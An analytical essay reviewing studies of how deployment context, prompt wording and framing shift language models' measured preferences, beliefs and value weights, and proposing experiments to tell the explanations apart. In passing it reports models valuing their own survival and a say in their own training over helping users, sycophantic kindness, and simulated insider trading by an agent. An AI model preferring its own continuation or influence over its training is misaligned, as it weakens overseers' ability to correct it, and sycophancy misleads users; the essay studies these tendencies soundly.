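Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of the deployment context on five models: two sizes of Llama 3, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. These four prompts had a line at the top naming the task ("You are writing a reddit post") and an instruction after the options to reason within that task. A fifth, neutral prompt contained only the question. The model could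 write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before it chose A or B. The full study contains over 1.2 million choices.

In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, most of them adapted from *Utility Engineering*. The researchers asked about each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times per context, 10 times in each order, and fitted a separate Thurstone model to each context. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts, ranging from 44% for the smaller Llama to 70% for Qwen and Claude.

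These two results are compatible because the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no context changes which of those is better. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still leaves room for a typical shift of about four places. The size of the shifts depended on the kind of outcome:

| Outcomes | Average change in rank between two contexts | Share of changes that were significant |
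|---|---|---|
| 100 animals of some species saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| A death averted or a year of life added, by region | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI systems gaining or losing power | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues point out that the least stable categories include human life and self-preservation, which matter most for safety. But the evidence on self-preservation is mixed. That category has only four outcomes, and three of the five models put them in the same order in every context. These outcomes moved mostly relative to the others on the list. The outcomes about human life are also very similar to one another, so a small change in utility can reorder them.

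Some of the changes would matter a great deal if they carried over to real decisions. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above averting a single death for six of the seven regions of the world where the death could occur. When it was writing for a vlog, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts it did so for none.

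### Exchange rates between outcomes

The researchers also calculated how many times as good one outcome is as another, with the utility of "no change" set to 0. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio among the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. The figure was 1.69 for the smaller Llama and 3.68 for Claude. The ratios in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

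A ratio can change even if the model's preference between the two outcomes doesn't. Suppose that averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, so the ratio is 3. If a new context lowers the model's utility for the status quo by 1, the researchers have to move the zero point, and the utilities become 4 and 2. The ratio falls to 2, although the difference between the utilities is the same. Mistral showed a strong dislike of the status quo in the Reddit context, so this may account for some of the variation. Random error also tends to widen the gap between the largest and smallest of five ratios.

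### Paraphrases, temperature and the neutral prompt

To find out how much of the variation comes from the exact words or from chance, Trhlik and colleagues used another experiment, in which the models compared 15 countries. Four of the questions had no correct answer, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were about democracy and life expectancy. The comparison covers only the larger Llama:

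| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording of the task | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

About 5% of such tests would come out significant by chance, so neither temperature nor paraphrasing had a clear effect on this measure. Paraphrasing did have some effect in a more sensitive test of each country's rank. It produced significant changes in 8.9% of comparisons, while changing the context did so in 35.6%.

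The next table shows how strongly the same model favoured the richer countries of the Global North on the four subjective questions. Each figure is the average rank of the Southern countries minus the average rank of the Northern countries, so a higher figure means a stronger preference for the North.

| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
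| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

This pattern fits the context view, which predicts similar weights for different wordings of one task and different weights for different tasks. Each of the five models also leaned more towards the South than its own average when writing a vlog, and more towards the North in the neutral version. Random error would be unlikely to shift all five models in the same direction.

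However, the paraphrases were mild. "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post", and the country names stayed the same. There was no paraphrase check for the 50 outcomes, so there is no paraphrase figure to compare with 2.47.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt, which states no task, is one context among many rather than a measure of what a model prefers without context. Its rankings were not close to an average of the others, and in the experiment with 50 outcomes, only the Reddit rankings differed more from the rest. The models' reasoning for the neutral version was also formal and full of hedges, more like a school essay than a vlog. If the conclusion is right, the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, which came from bare questions, are specific to the neutral context.

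### What the change of task changes

The lung cancer study changed the descriptions of the treatments but not the treatments themselves. Trhlik and colleagues kept the descriptions of the outcomes the same and changed the task around them. Their two prompts are therefore not simply equivalent descriptions, and whether the shifts count as framing effects depends on whether the task is relevant to the choice.

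A task can be a relevant fact, as when a writer gives accuracy more weight in a news article than in a Reddit post. But it is hard to see why the kind of text someone is writing should affect whether saving 100 cows is better than saving 100 salmon. The view that each context brings its own weights seems least plausible for choices about animals, and those choices shifted the most.

In some cases the task may change which outcome the words describe. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes are addressed to "you", such as "You owe someone $10,000". In the neutral version this presumably refers to the model, but in a vlog script it could refer to the person in front of the camera. That might help explain why Claude ranked debts higher in the Reddit context, but it can't explain the changes for animals or for deaths in other countries.

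Another possibility is that the task changes whose judgment the model is expressing. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities changed drastically when they told it to be a particular politician, and asking for a Reddit post may have a weaker effect of the same kind. Trhlik and colleagues chose tasks instead of characters because giving a model a task doesn't involve telling it to be someone else, but they point out that a model writing a vlog script speaks as the user who will deliver it. When writing for Reddit, Claude became relatively more favourable to a crash in American house prices. This seems more like a guess about what Reddit users would say than a change in how much Claude values cheap housing.

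If the model is guessing what a typical author would prefer, its own weights may be the same in all five contexts. The text it writes before choosing could strengthen the effect of context, since a choice at the end of a Reddit post has to fit the rest of the post. Qwen's exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 when it had to answer without it. Trhlik and colleagues infer that reasoning amplifies the effect of context but doesn't create it. In the country experiment, though, 41 of the larger Llama's 60 differences were significant without reasoning, compared with 22 with reasoning, which they attribute to its answers being less noisy without reasoning.

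The task could also be irrelevant, with a word like "vlog" pushing the model towards certain answers regardless of what it infers about the author or the audience. The shift would then be a framing effect in the loose sense, because anyone who considers the task irrelevant should treat the prompts as equivalent. The paraphrases show that replacing "writing" with "composing" hardly matters, but they can't rule out an effect of the genre's name because they all kept it. The word "reddit", for example, always appeared together with the situation of writing for Reddit.

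Claude's answers to questions about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, even though a country's life expectancy is the same in an essay as in a vlog. Giving less weight to accuracy in some contexts could explain these differences, but a change in which countries Claude prefers could not. Some of the changes on the subjective questions may also have little to do with how much Claude values each country.

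Trhlik and colleagues say their study doesn't show whether context changes the model's preferences or its inferences about what the user expects, and that their claims about context hold either way. That is true of the practical claim that a measurement from one context may not apply in another. They also suggest that the effect comes from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, because it appears in models from three countries and with different designs. But all five models had also been trained later to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

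### Weights fitted to polite speech

The rankings of outcomes don't show which values are behind them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimated value weights directly, using a model of politeness that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The prompt states the expert's real opinion, from 1 to 5 stars, and offers eight possible replies, such as "not amazing". Each reply $u$ has a total utility of

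$$U(u) = w_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + w_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + w_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The first term measures how informative the reply is, as the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the real number of stars. The second measures how kind it is, as the average number of stars the listener would infer. The third measures self-presentation, as how well the reply conveys the balance between being informative and being kind that the speaker wants to project. This balance, $\phi$, is 1 for a speaker who wants to seem purely informative and 0 for one who wants to seem purely kind.

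Here is a made-up example for a one-star cake, leaving out self-presentation:

| Reply | Chance the listener infers one star | Average stars inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.2 | 2.5 |

If informing has a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, "terrible" scores 0.20 and "not amazing" scores −0.38. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" scores higher, with 0.86 against 0.63. A researcher who knows what the replies mean to listeners can infer the weights from the choices.

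Murthy and colleagues estimated those meanings by asking each language model whether a speaker with a given opinion would think the cake was, for example, "not amazing". They then measured how the weights changed when they told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Telling the models to be informative raised the weight on informing and the value of $\phi$. Telling them to make the listener feel good lowered both, and mainly increased the weight on self-presentation rather than kindness. Murthy and colleagues compare this pattern to sycophancy, in which a model tries to seem kind without giving the listener much of value.

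The models reacted more strongly to these instructions than people did. In the original human study, the fitted $\phi$ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative and 0.37 for people trying to be kind.

These results show that fitted value weights can move in a sensible direction, but the model's own weights may not have changed. The prompt stated the speaker's goals and asked what such a speaker would say, so a model with fixed value weights could answer by predicting a person with different ones. The fit was also far from perfect, with an average squared error of 0.03 on new data, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random.

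The study also varied the wording, asking "what would you say?", "what should I say?" or what a named person would say. This comes closer to testing the effect of description, though the three versions differ in who is speaking. Murthy and colleagues report the weights averaged over the three, so the published figures don't show how much the change of speaker matters.

The study also provides evidence about where such weights come from. The researchers trained versions of Llama and Qwen on two sets of ratings, one that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions and another that emphasised being harmless and helpful. The first led to a higher weight on informing and the second to a higher weight on kindness, as one would expect if reinforcement shapes values. But Llama and Qwen still differed by more than the choice of ratings could explain. Both had already learned to follow instructions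 before the experiment, so the difference could come from the text they were first trained on or from earlier reinforcement.

### Who is asking

Anthropic studied how the person asking affects the answers of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and reported the work in the model's April 2026 system card. The researchers first asked the model what it would change about its own situation, and its suggestions included having a say in its own training. They then asked whether it would rather get one of these changes from Anthropic or succeed at something useful, such as saving a user several hours of work.

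The answer depended on how the question was framed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, chose the change to its own situation 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when the prompt began "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team", and 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Claude Mythos Preview chose it 59% of the time when the question was neutral, and 83% and 91% with the other two framings, though the card is inconsistent about which of those framings produced which figure.

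Rewording had a much smaller effect. When Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, Claude Mythos Preview disagreed with its majority answer only 8% of the time. As in the study of deployment contexts, the model's answers were fairly stable within a framing but shifted between framings.

The added sentences also convey information. A welfare team may be able to act on the answer, so mentioning it could make the model think that the choice is real. The note about training makes a claim about the model's own judgment, which gives the model a reason to correct its answer if it believes the claim. Both effects could therefore come from changes in the model's beliefs. They could also occur because talk of welfare activates a different set of value weights, and the percentages alone don't distinguish these explanations.

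The system card also compares the model's internal activity under four versions of a question about which of two tasks it prefers. In the formal, casual and "most enjoy" versions, the tasks it ranked highly tended to activate its representations of emotions such as awe and infatuation. In the "most helpful" version, a high ranking was most strongly associated with its representation of desperation. The basis of the ranking apparently stayed much the same when the tone was more casual, but changed when the question was about helpfulness. We would expect this from a model that had understood the question, whether or not its value weights had changed.

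Under every framing, Claude Mythos Preview chose changes to its own situation most often, followed by Opus 4.6 and then Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's figures rose only from 40% to 45% and 57%. The ranking of the models can therefore stay the same across contexts even when every percentage changes. Anthropic concludes that the rates "reflect both the model and the context in which the question is asked".

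## Experiments that could tell the views apart

Anthropic's percentages fit several explanations because each sentence added to the prompt changed more than one thing. To decide between the four views, an experimenter has to vary the facts, the wording and the task separately, and find out what the model believes as well as what it chooses. The views then make different predictions:

| What changes | Fixed utility with noise | Inferred world | Wording | Context weights |
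|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only, same beliefs | No change beyond the noise floor | No change beyond the noise floor | Choices change | Choices change only if the words suggest another kind of text |
| Wording only, different beliefs | No change beyond the noise floor | Choices follow the new beliefs | Choices can change in a way the beliefs don't explain | Choices follow the new beliefs, and also the kind of text |
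| Task only, same options | No change beyond the noise floor | Choices change only if the task is evidence about something that matters | Choices follow the words that name the task | Choices follow the task, however the prompt names it |

The first two rows assume that the texts are equivalent. If the texts describe different outcomes, all four views allow the choices to differ. All four also allow choices to change with the facts, so changing the facts can't distinguish between the views. It does show whether the model is reading the prompt carefully, and how much the choices change gives a scale for judging the size of a wording effect.

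### Varying the facts and the wording separately

For the assistant with bad news, this takes four prompts. Two of them describe a 20% risk, as "an 80% chance that the user is safe" or "a 20% chance that the user is at risk". The other two describe an 80% risk in the same two ways. Suppose the assistant tells the user at these rates:

| | "Safe" wording | "At risk" wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk | 0.85 | 0.60 |
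| 80% risk | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Within each column, only the facts differ, and the higher risk lowers the rate of telling by 0.45. Within each row, only the wording differs, and the "at risk" version lowers the rate by 0.25. Changing the wording therefore has more than half the effect of quadrupling the risk.

If the experimenter runs each prompt 100 times, the standard error of the difference between two cells in a row is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.25 is very unlikely to be chance. If the texts are equivalent, this counts against a fixed utility with random error. But it doesn't yet prove a framing effect in the strict sense, because the wording may have changed the assistant's beliefs. Suppose the rates follow a Bradley–Terry model in which every gap in utility is multiplied by about 4.5. Two quite different assistants would then produce them:

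| Prompt | Rate of telling | Belief shift: risk the assistant believes | Change of weights: honesty if safe / at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, "safe" | 0.85 | 1% | 0.77 / 0.37 |
| 20% risk, "at risk" | 0.60 | 39% | 0.63 / 0.23 |
| 80% risk, "safe" | 0.40 | 61% | 0.77 / 0.37 |
| 80% risk, "at risk" | 0.15 | 99% | 0.63 / 0.23 |

The assistant whose beliefs shift always uses the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but its estimate of the risk differs from the stated one. The assistant whose weights change believes the stated risk and gives honesty less weight after reading "at risk". Running the same four prompts more times would never distinguish the two assistants.

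The experimenter should still repeat identical prompts, using the same temperature as in the main experiment. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, report that DeepSeek V3.1 engaged in simulated insider trading in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. The experiment also needs several versions of each wording, because repeats measure only the variation between runs of the same prompt. If paraphrases of the "safe" prompt also move the rate by 0.25, the effect is not specific to the words "at risk".

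The answer format can also affect the result. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a preference for "yes" could be a preference for the word or for the verdict. To separate the two, it uses neutral labels, A and B, and independently varies their meanings and their order. The same method would show whether "at risk" makes the assistant favour waiting or only the word "wait".

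### Two studies that cross facts with wording

For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They varied each scenario across four probabilities of success and three wordings. In one scenario, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. In the gain wording, the investment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive financial outcome, and in the loss wording, it has a 40% chance of not leading to one. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

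The models answered the gain and loss versions differently in 32.4% of cases, from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Answers switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. The loss version usually moved the advice one step towards caution, from uncertain to no (1,301 of the 2,153 changes) or from yes to uncertain (681).

In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the two versions disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for repeats of the same prompt. Noise explains only a small part of this disagreement. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the advice changed with the probability of success, so we can't compare the effects of the wording and the facts, as we could for the assistant.

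Each model also rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5. The loss version raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. A risk rating combines how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be, so the models could have come to believe failure was more likely, or they could have kept the same probabilities and cared more about failure.

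Libert and colleagues had nine models act as agents in three scenarios. Each scenario had five levels of stakes, with five full paraphrases at each level. In one scenario, a chemical leak develops while the agent is under orders to wait for legal review. The possible harm ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. In another, the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The extra cost ranges from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Each model faced every combination of stakes and paraphrase 100 times.

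Their measure of stability removes the noise before judging the wording:

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{s_j^2 - \bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/n}{v_{\max}}}$$

Here $J$ is the number of levels of stakes, $s_j^2$ is the variance of the choice rates between wordings at level $j$, $\bar p_j$ is the average rate at that level, and $n$ is the number of runs per prompt. The subtracted term is the variance expected from chance alone (a negative result counts as zero), and $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $s_j^2$. For the assistant, $s_j^2$ is 0.031 at both levels of risk, chance accounts for 0.002 of it, and $v_{\max}$ is 0.5 with two wordings. That gives a stability of 0.76, where 1 would mean the wording had no effect beyond noise.

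The models responded to the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the choice rate stayed roughly constant or moved mainly in one direction as the stakes rose. But the wording also had large effects. For eight of the nine models, the choice rate varied by more than 50 percentage points across the five paraphrases in at least one combination of scenario and stakes level. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are each model's largest gaps out of 15 combinations, so a typical gap is smaller.

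Libert and colleagues intended every paraphrase to preserve all the morally relevant features, but they rewrote the whole scenario each time, and a full rewrite can easily make an order sound firmer or a danger more certain. They didn't ask the models what they believed about the situation, which would have helped detect such changes. They offer two interpretations and acknowledge that the data fit both. Each model may have a settled policy that the wording distorts, or it may have no policy apart from its responses to particular texts.

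### Measuring what the model believes

An obvious way to distinguish the two assistants is to ask each one, in a new conversation, how likely the user is to be at risk. For the prompts with a 20% risk, the assistant with the belief shift should answer 1% or 39%, depending on the wording, and the assistant with the change of weights should answer 20% for either wording.

A model may copy the figure from the prompt, which could hide a shift in its beliefs. A better question is about something relevant that the prompt doesn't state, such as how likely the user is to come to harm after hearing the news tonight. If the answers differ between wordings, the experimenter has evidence that the model's beliefs shifted.

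The answers may still differ from the beliefs that guide the model's choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this and applied it to medical diagnosis. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, and in a separate conversation ask it what to do. If the reported probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then among patients given the same probability, the model's choice of action shouldn't help predict who is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for 200 patients and would treat 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 are ill, compared with 20 of the other 100, the model was using information that it left out of its report.

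Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind, though they were small for the strongest models. The test's only assumption about the model's utility is that it doesn't depend directly on the prompt, since a utility that did could fit any pattern of actions. The test also requires the truth about each case, so it can use hospital records of who was ill, but it can't be applied to invented users, because there is no fact about whether they were at risk.

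Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimate beliefs from many answers instead of one. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. Three sets of decision questions described the same incentives differently. For example, in one set the model should act if the probability is above one-third, in another missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and in the third a bet wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. An agent that maximises its expected score would act when the probability is above one-third in all three.

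For each case, Smolin and Wilder fit a single number to represent the model's belief, then worked out how high it had to be for the model to act half the time. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the question was about a bet, while the strongest models showed little difference between framings. They note that caution about bets could be ordinary risk aversion. In the best models, using a single reported probability to predict the other answers gave more than 90% of the improvement over chance that the full set of answers gave.

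That is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure beliefs by asking, but the method assumes that a model has the same belief about a case in all three framings. If the word "bet" made a model less confident, the method would wrongly record a higher threshold. An experimenter could separate changes in belief from changes in threshold by asking the assistant several questions about the user after the "safe" wording and several after the "at risk" wording, then estimating its belief separately for each.

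The same doubts apply to how much weight a language model gives each attribute of its options. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits simple models to a language model's choices to work out which attributes matter most to it, then compares these priorities with the ones it reports when asked. An experimenter could do this under each wording, but a change in the reported priorities would be weak evidence unless the language model's choices changed to match.

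### Removing the news from the wording

Another experiment could prevent the belief shift by stating the risk in the prompt and adding that a coin toss decided whether to describe it in terms of safety or danger. The wording is then no longer evidence about the user. If the gap of 0.25 disappears, that supports the belief account, and if it remains, that supports the wording account or the context account.

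The model may disbelieve the statement or ignore it. An announcement about a coin toss is also so unusual in a request for help that the model could conclude it is being tested and behave differently. The experimenter should therefore include the announcement in all four prompts and check that the effect of the facts is still about 0.45.

Extra facts also leave a model less to infer from the wording, but the information cards that Chandramouli and Gernand offered rarely closed the gap between gain and loss wordings. The gap was within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. It was clearly larger than that in 10, and the other 6 were inconclusive. This is evidence against the belief account but can't refute it, because no set of cards covers everything a model might infer. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning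 models largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

### Whether the model recognises the equivalence

Zhang and colleagues had two people check that every pair of prompts described the same problem. This shows that the prompts are equivalent to a human reader, but constructive decision theory predicts that the wording stops mattering only when the agent itself accepts that they are equivalent. The experimenter should therefore ask the model whether the two descriptions give the user the same chance of being at risk, and analyse separately the pairs that it judges equivalent. If the model still responds differently to the two descriptions in those pairs, while its beliefs stay the same, that would be good evidence that it values the wording.

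A model that tends to agree would call any two similar texts equivalent, so the test needs some similar pairs that aren't equivalent. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) uses moral scenarios in which a slight rewording changes the meaning a great deal. Even a model that passes this check may recognize equivalence only when it sees both texts. When it reads just one, it may choose without working out the other.

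Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this when they told models to identify both probabilities before giving advice and to ignore whether the phrasing was positive or negative. The rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, still far above the noise floor, which suggests that missing the link isn't the whole explanation. However, the models had to reply in a fixed format with only a brief explanation, so they may not have identified both probabilities first.

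Showing both descriptions at once seems to solve the problem, but it doesn't show why the original wordings had an effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the probability in each prompt with a sentence giving both figures, only 6.7% of answers changed. The gain and loss prompts then contained the same sentence, so the remaining changes could only be noise. The method is still useful for a company that can rewrite its users' questions.

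The same is true of the two assistants. If the prompt contains both descriptions and their effects cancel out, the assistant whose beliefs shifted believes the stated 20%, and the assistant whose weights changed returns to 0.7 and 0.3. Both then tell the user about 74% of the time. Giving both figures in two different orders would be more informative. A missing figure couldn't then explain any remaining gap, although a model might still infer from the order what worries the writer.

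### Stated and revealed preferences

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, changed both facts and wording, but they didn't analyse the two separately. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, each in 11 phrasings. The answers gave the model's stated preference. Its revealed preference came from 124 more specific prompts, such as one about a self-driving car that can swerve. The published examples of these prompts change quite different things:

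| Change between two prompts | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Swerving hits two people instead of one | The facts |
| Swerving has a 50% chance of hitting two people instead of being certain to | The facts |
| "You" receive the basic item and another customer the premium one, instead of the reverse | The facts, though both versions ask for the likely reason |
| Most other players have chosen the gamble | Evidence, with the same options and odds |
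| Kate chooses between two men, instead of Peter between two women | The people, whose sex may or may not be relevant |
| "200 individuals die" instead of "100 individuals are saved" | Mainly the wording |

Only the last of these is meant to test framing, and its two versions are not clearly equivalent. Neither prompt states how many people are infected, so the reader has to infer a total of 300 from the other option, which is described as a gamble with the lives of 300 people. A reader who doesn't make that inference could take "100 individuals are saved" to leave open what happens to everyone else.

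The 11 phrasings of each general question should also differ only in wording, but some may also differ in meaning. GPT-4.1 agreed in ten phrasings that pay should depend on an employee's contribution. It disagreed when the question was about "individual input", which could mean hours worked rather than results.

Gu and colleagues measure the difference between how often a model states a principle and how often its specific choices follow it. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. They left out Claude, which usually declined to take a side on the general questions. A model's answer to a general question is therefore a poor guide to its choice in a particular case.

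The averages reported by Gu and colleagues can't show that wording causes the difference between how often a model agrees with a general principle and how often it follows that principle in specific cases. Suppose a model always accepts sacrificing one person to save five, and always rejects sacrificing two. If the specific cases were split evenly between these, the model would agree with the principle every time but follow it half the time, a difference of 0.5, even though its utility never changed. Gu and colleagues don't break down their results by type of change or report repeats of identical prompts, so their averages combine reasonable responses to new facts with framing effects and noise.

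One of their examples also shows the limits of asking a model to explain its choices. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the higher-earning one for Kate. When it was asked to justify the second choice, its answer was about compatibility and didn't mention Kate's sex, the main thing that had changed.

None of these studies makes all the measurements needed to decide between the four views:

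| | Facts varied | Wording varied | Identical prompts repeated | Beliefs measured | Model asked about equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | For three models | Only a risk rating | No |
| Libert and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Smolin and Wilder | Yes | Yes | For two models | Yes, but one belief for all framings | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | In some prompts | No | No | No |

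### Whether the context is a relevant fact

A crossed design can also help with deployment contexts. The Reddit prompts that Trhlik and colleagues used always combined the name of the site with the situation of writing for it. An experimenter could separate the name from what readers expect:

| Prompt | Inferred world | Wording | Context weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Reddit, but readers will rely on the post as a record | As honest as in a news article | As honest as in other Reddit posts | As honest as in other Reddit posts |
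| Describes a forum where strangers joke, without naming Reddit | As honest as in other Reddit posts | No shift, if the name caused it | As honest as in other Reddit posts |

The predictions in the last column assume that the model recognises a Reddit post by its form. If a change of readership alone counts as a change of context, the context account makes the same predictions here as the belief account. A defender of the context account therefore has to say in advance what counts as the same context.

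An experiment can show which feature of the prompt a model responds to, but not whether it should. For example, people can disagree about whether the change of narrator should matter in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of quarrels. The experimenter has to decide which features are relevant before seeing the results. Otherwise, any shift in the model's answers can be excused afterwards as a response to the situation.

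### Comparing the model's internal states

A researcher with access to a model's hidden states doesn't have to rely on what the model reports. *StateSwap* (2026) tests whether framing has a causal effect inside the model. Two prompts ask the same multiple-choice question with different instructions, one focused on supporting an answer and the other on eliminating answers. Both prompts end with the same added marker. The researchers replace the hidden state at the marker in one prompt with the state from the other and check whether the model's behaviour changes. These framings are instructions for solving a problem, so the method would need to be adapted to test equivalent descriptions of an option.

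*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem, whether a model's internal response to a moral sentence depends on its content or on a cue word. The researchers compare 80 pairs of sentences that differ in moral content with 107 pairs that involve some other standard, using the same templates and edits of the same size. They also present every pair without the cue word. The words "safe" and "at risk" need a similar control, because a model's internal states will differ between any two texts, so a difference alone doesn't show whether it concerns the user or the vocabulary.

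Combining the two methods could distinguish a belief shift from a change of weights. A researcher would look for a direction in the hidden state that tracks how much danger the user is in, using prompts that describe the user's condition without the words "safe" or "risk". She would then give the assistant the "at risk" prompt and reset its hidden state, along that direction only, to the value it has after the "safe" prompt. If the rate of telling rose from 0.60 to 0.85, the wording would have worked by changing what the assistant believed about the user. If the rate stayed at 0.60, a change in its weights would be the likelier explanation, provided that the same intervention could reproduce the effect of changing the stated risk from 20% to 80%.
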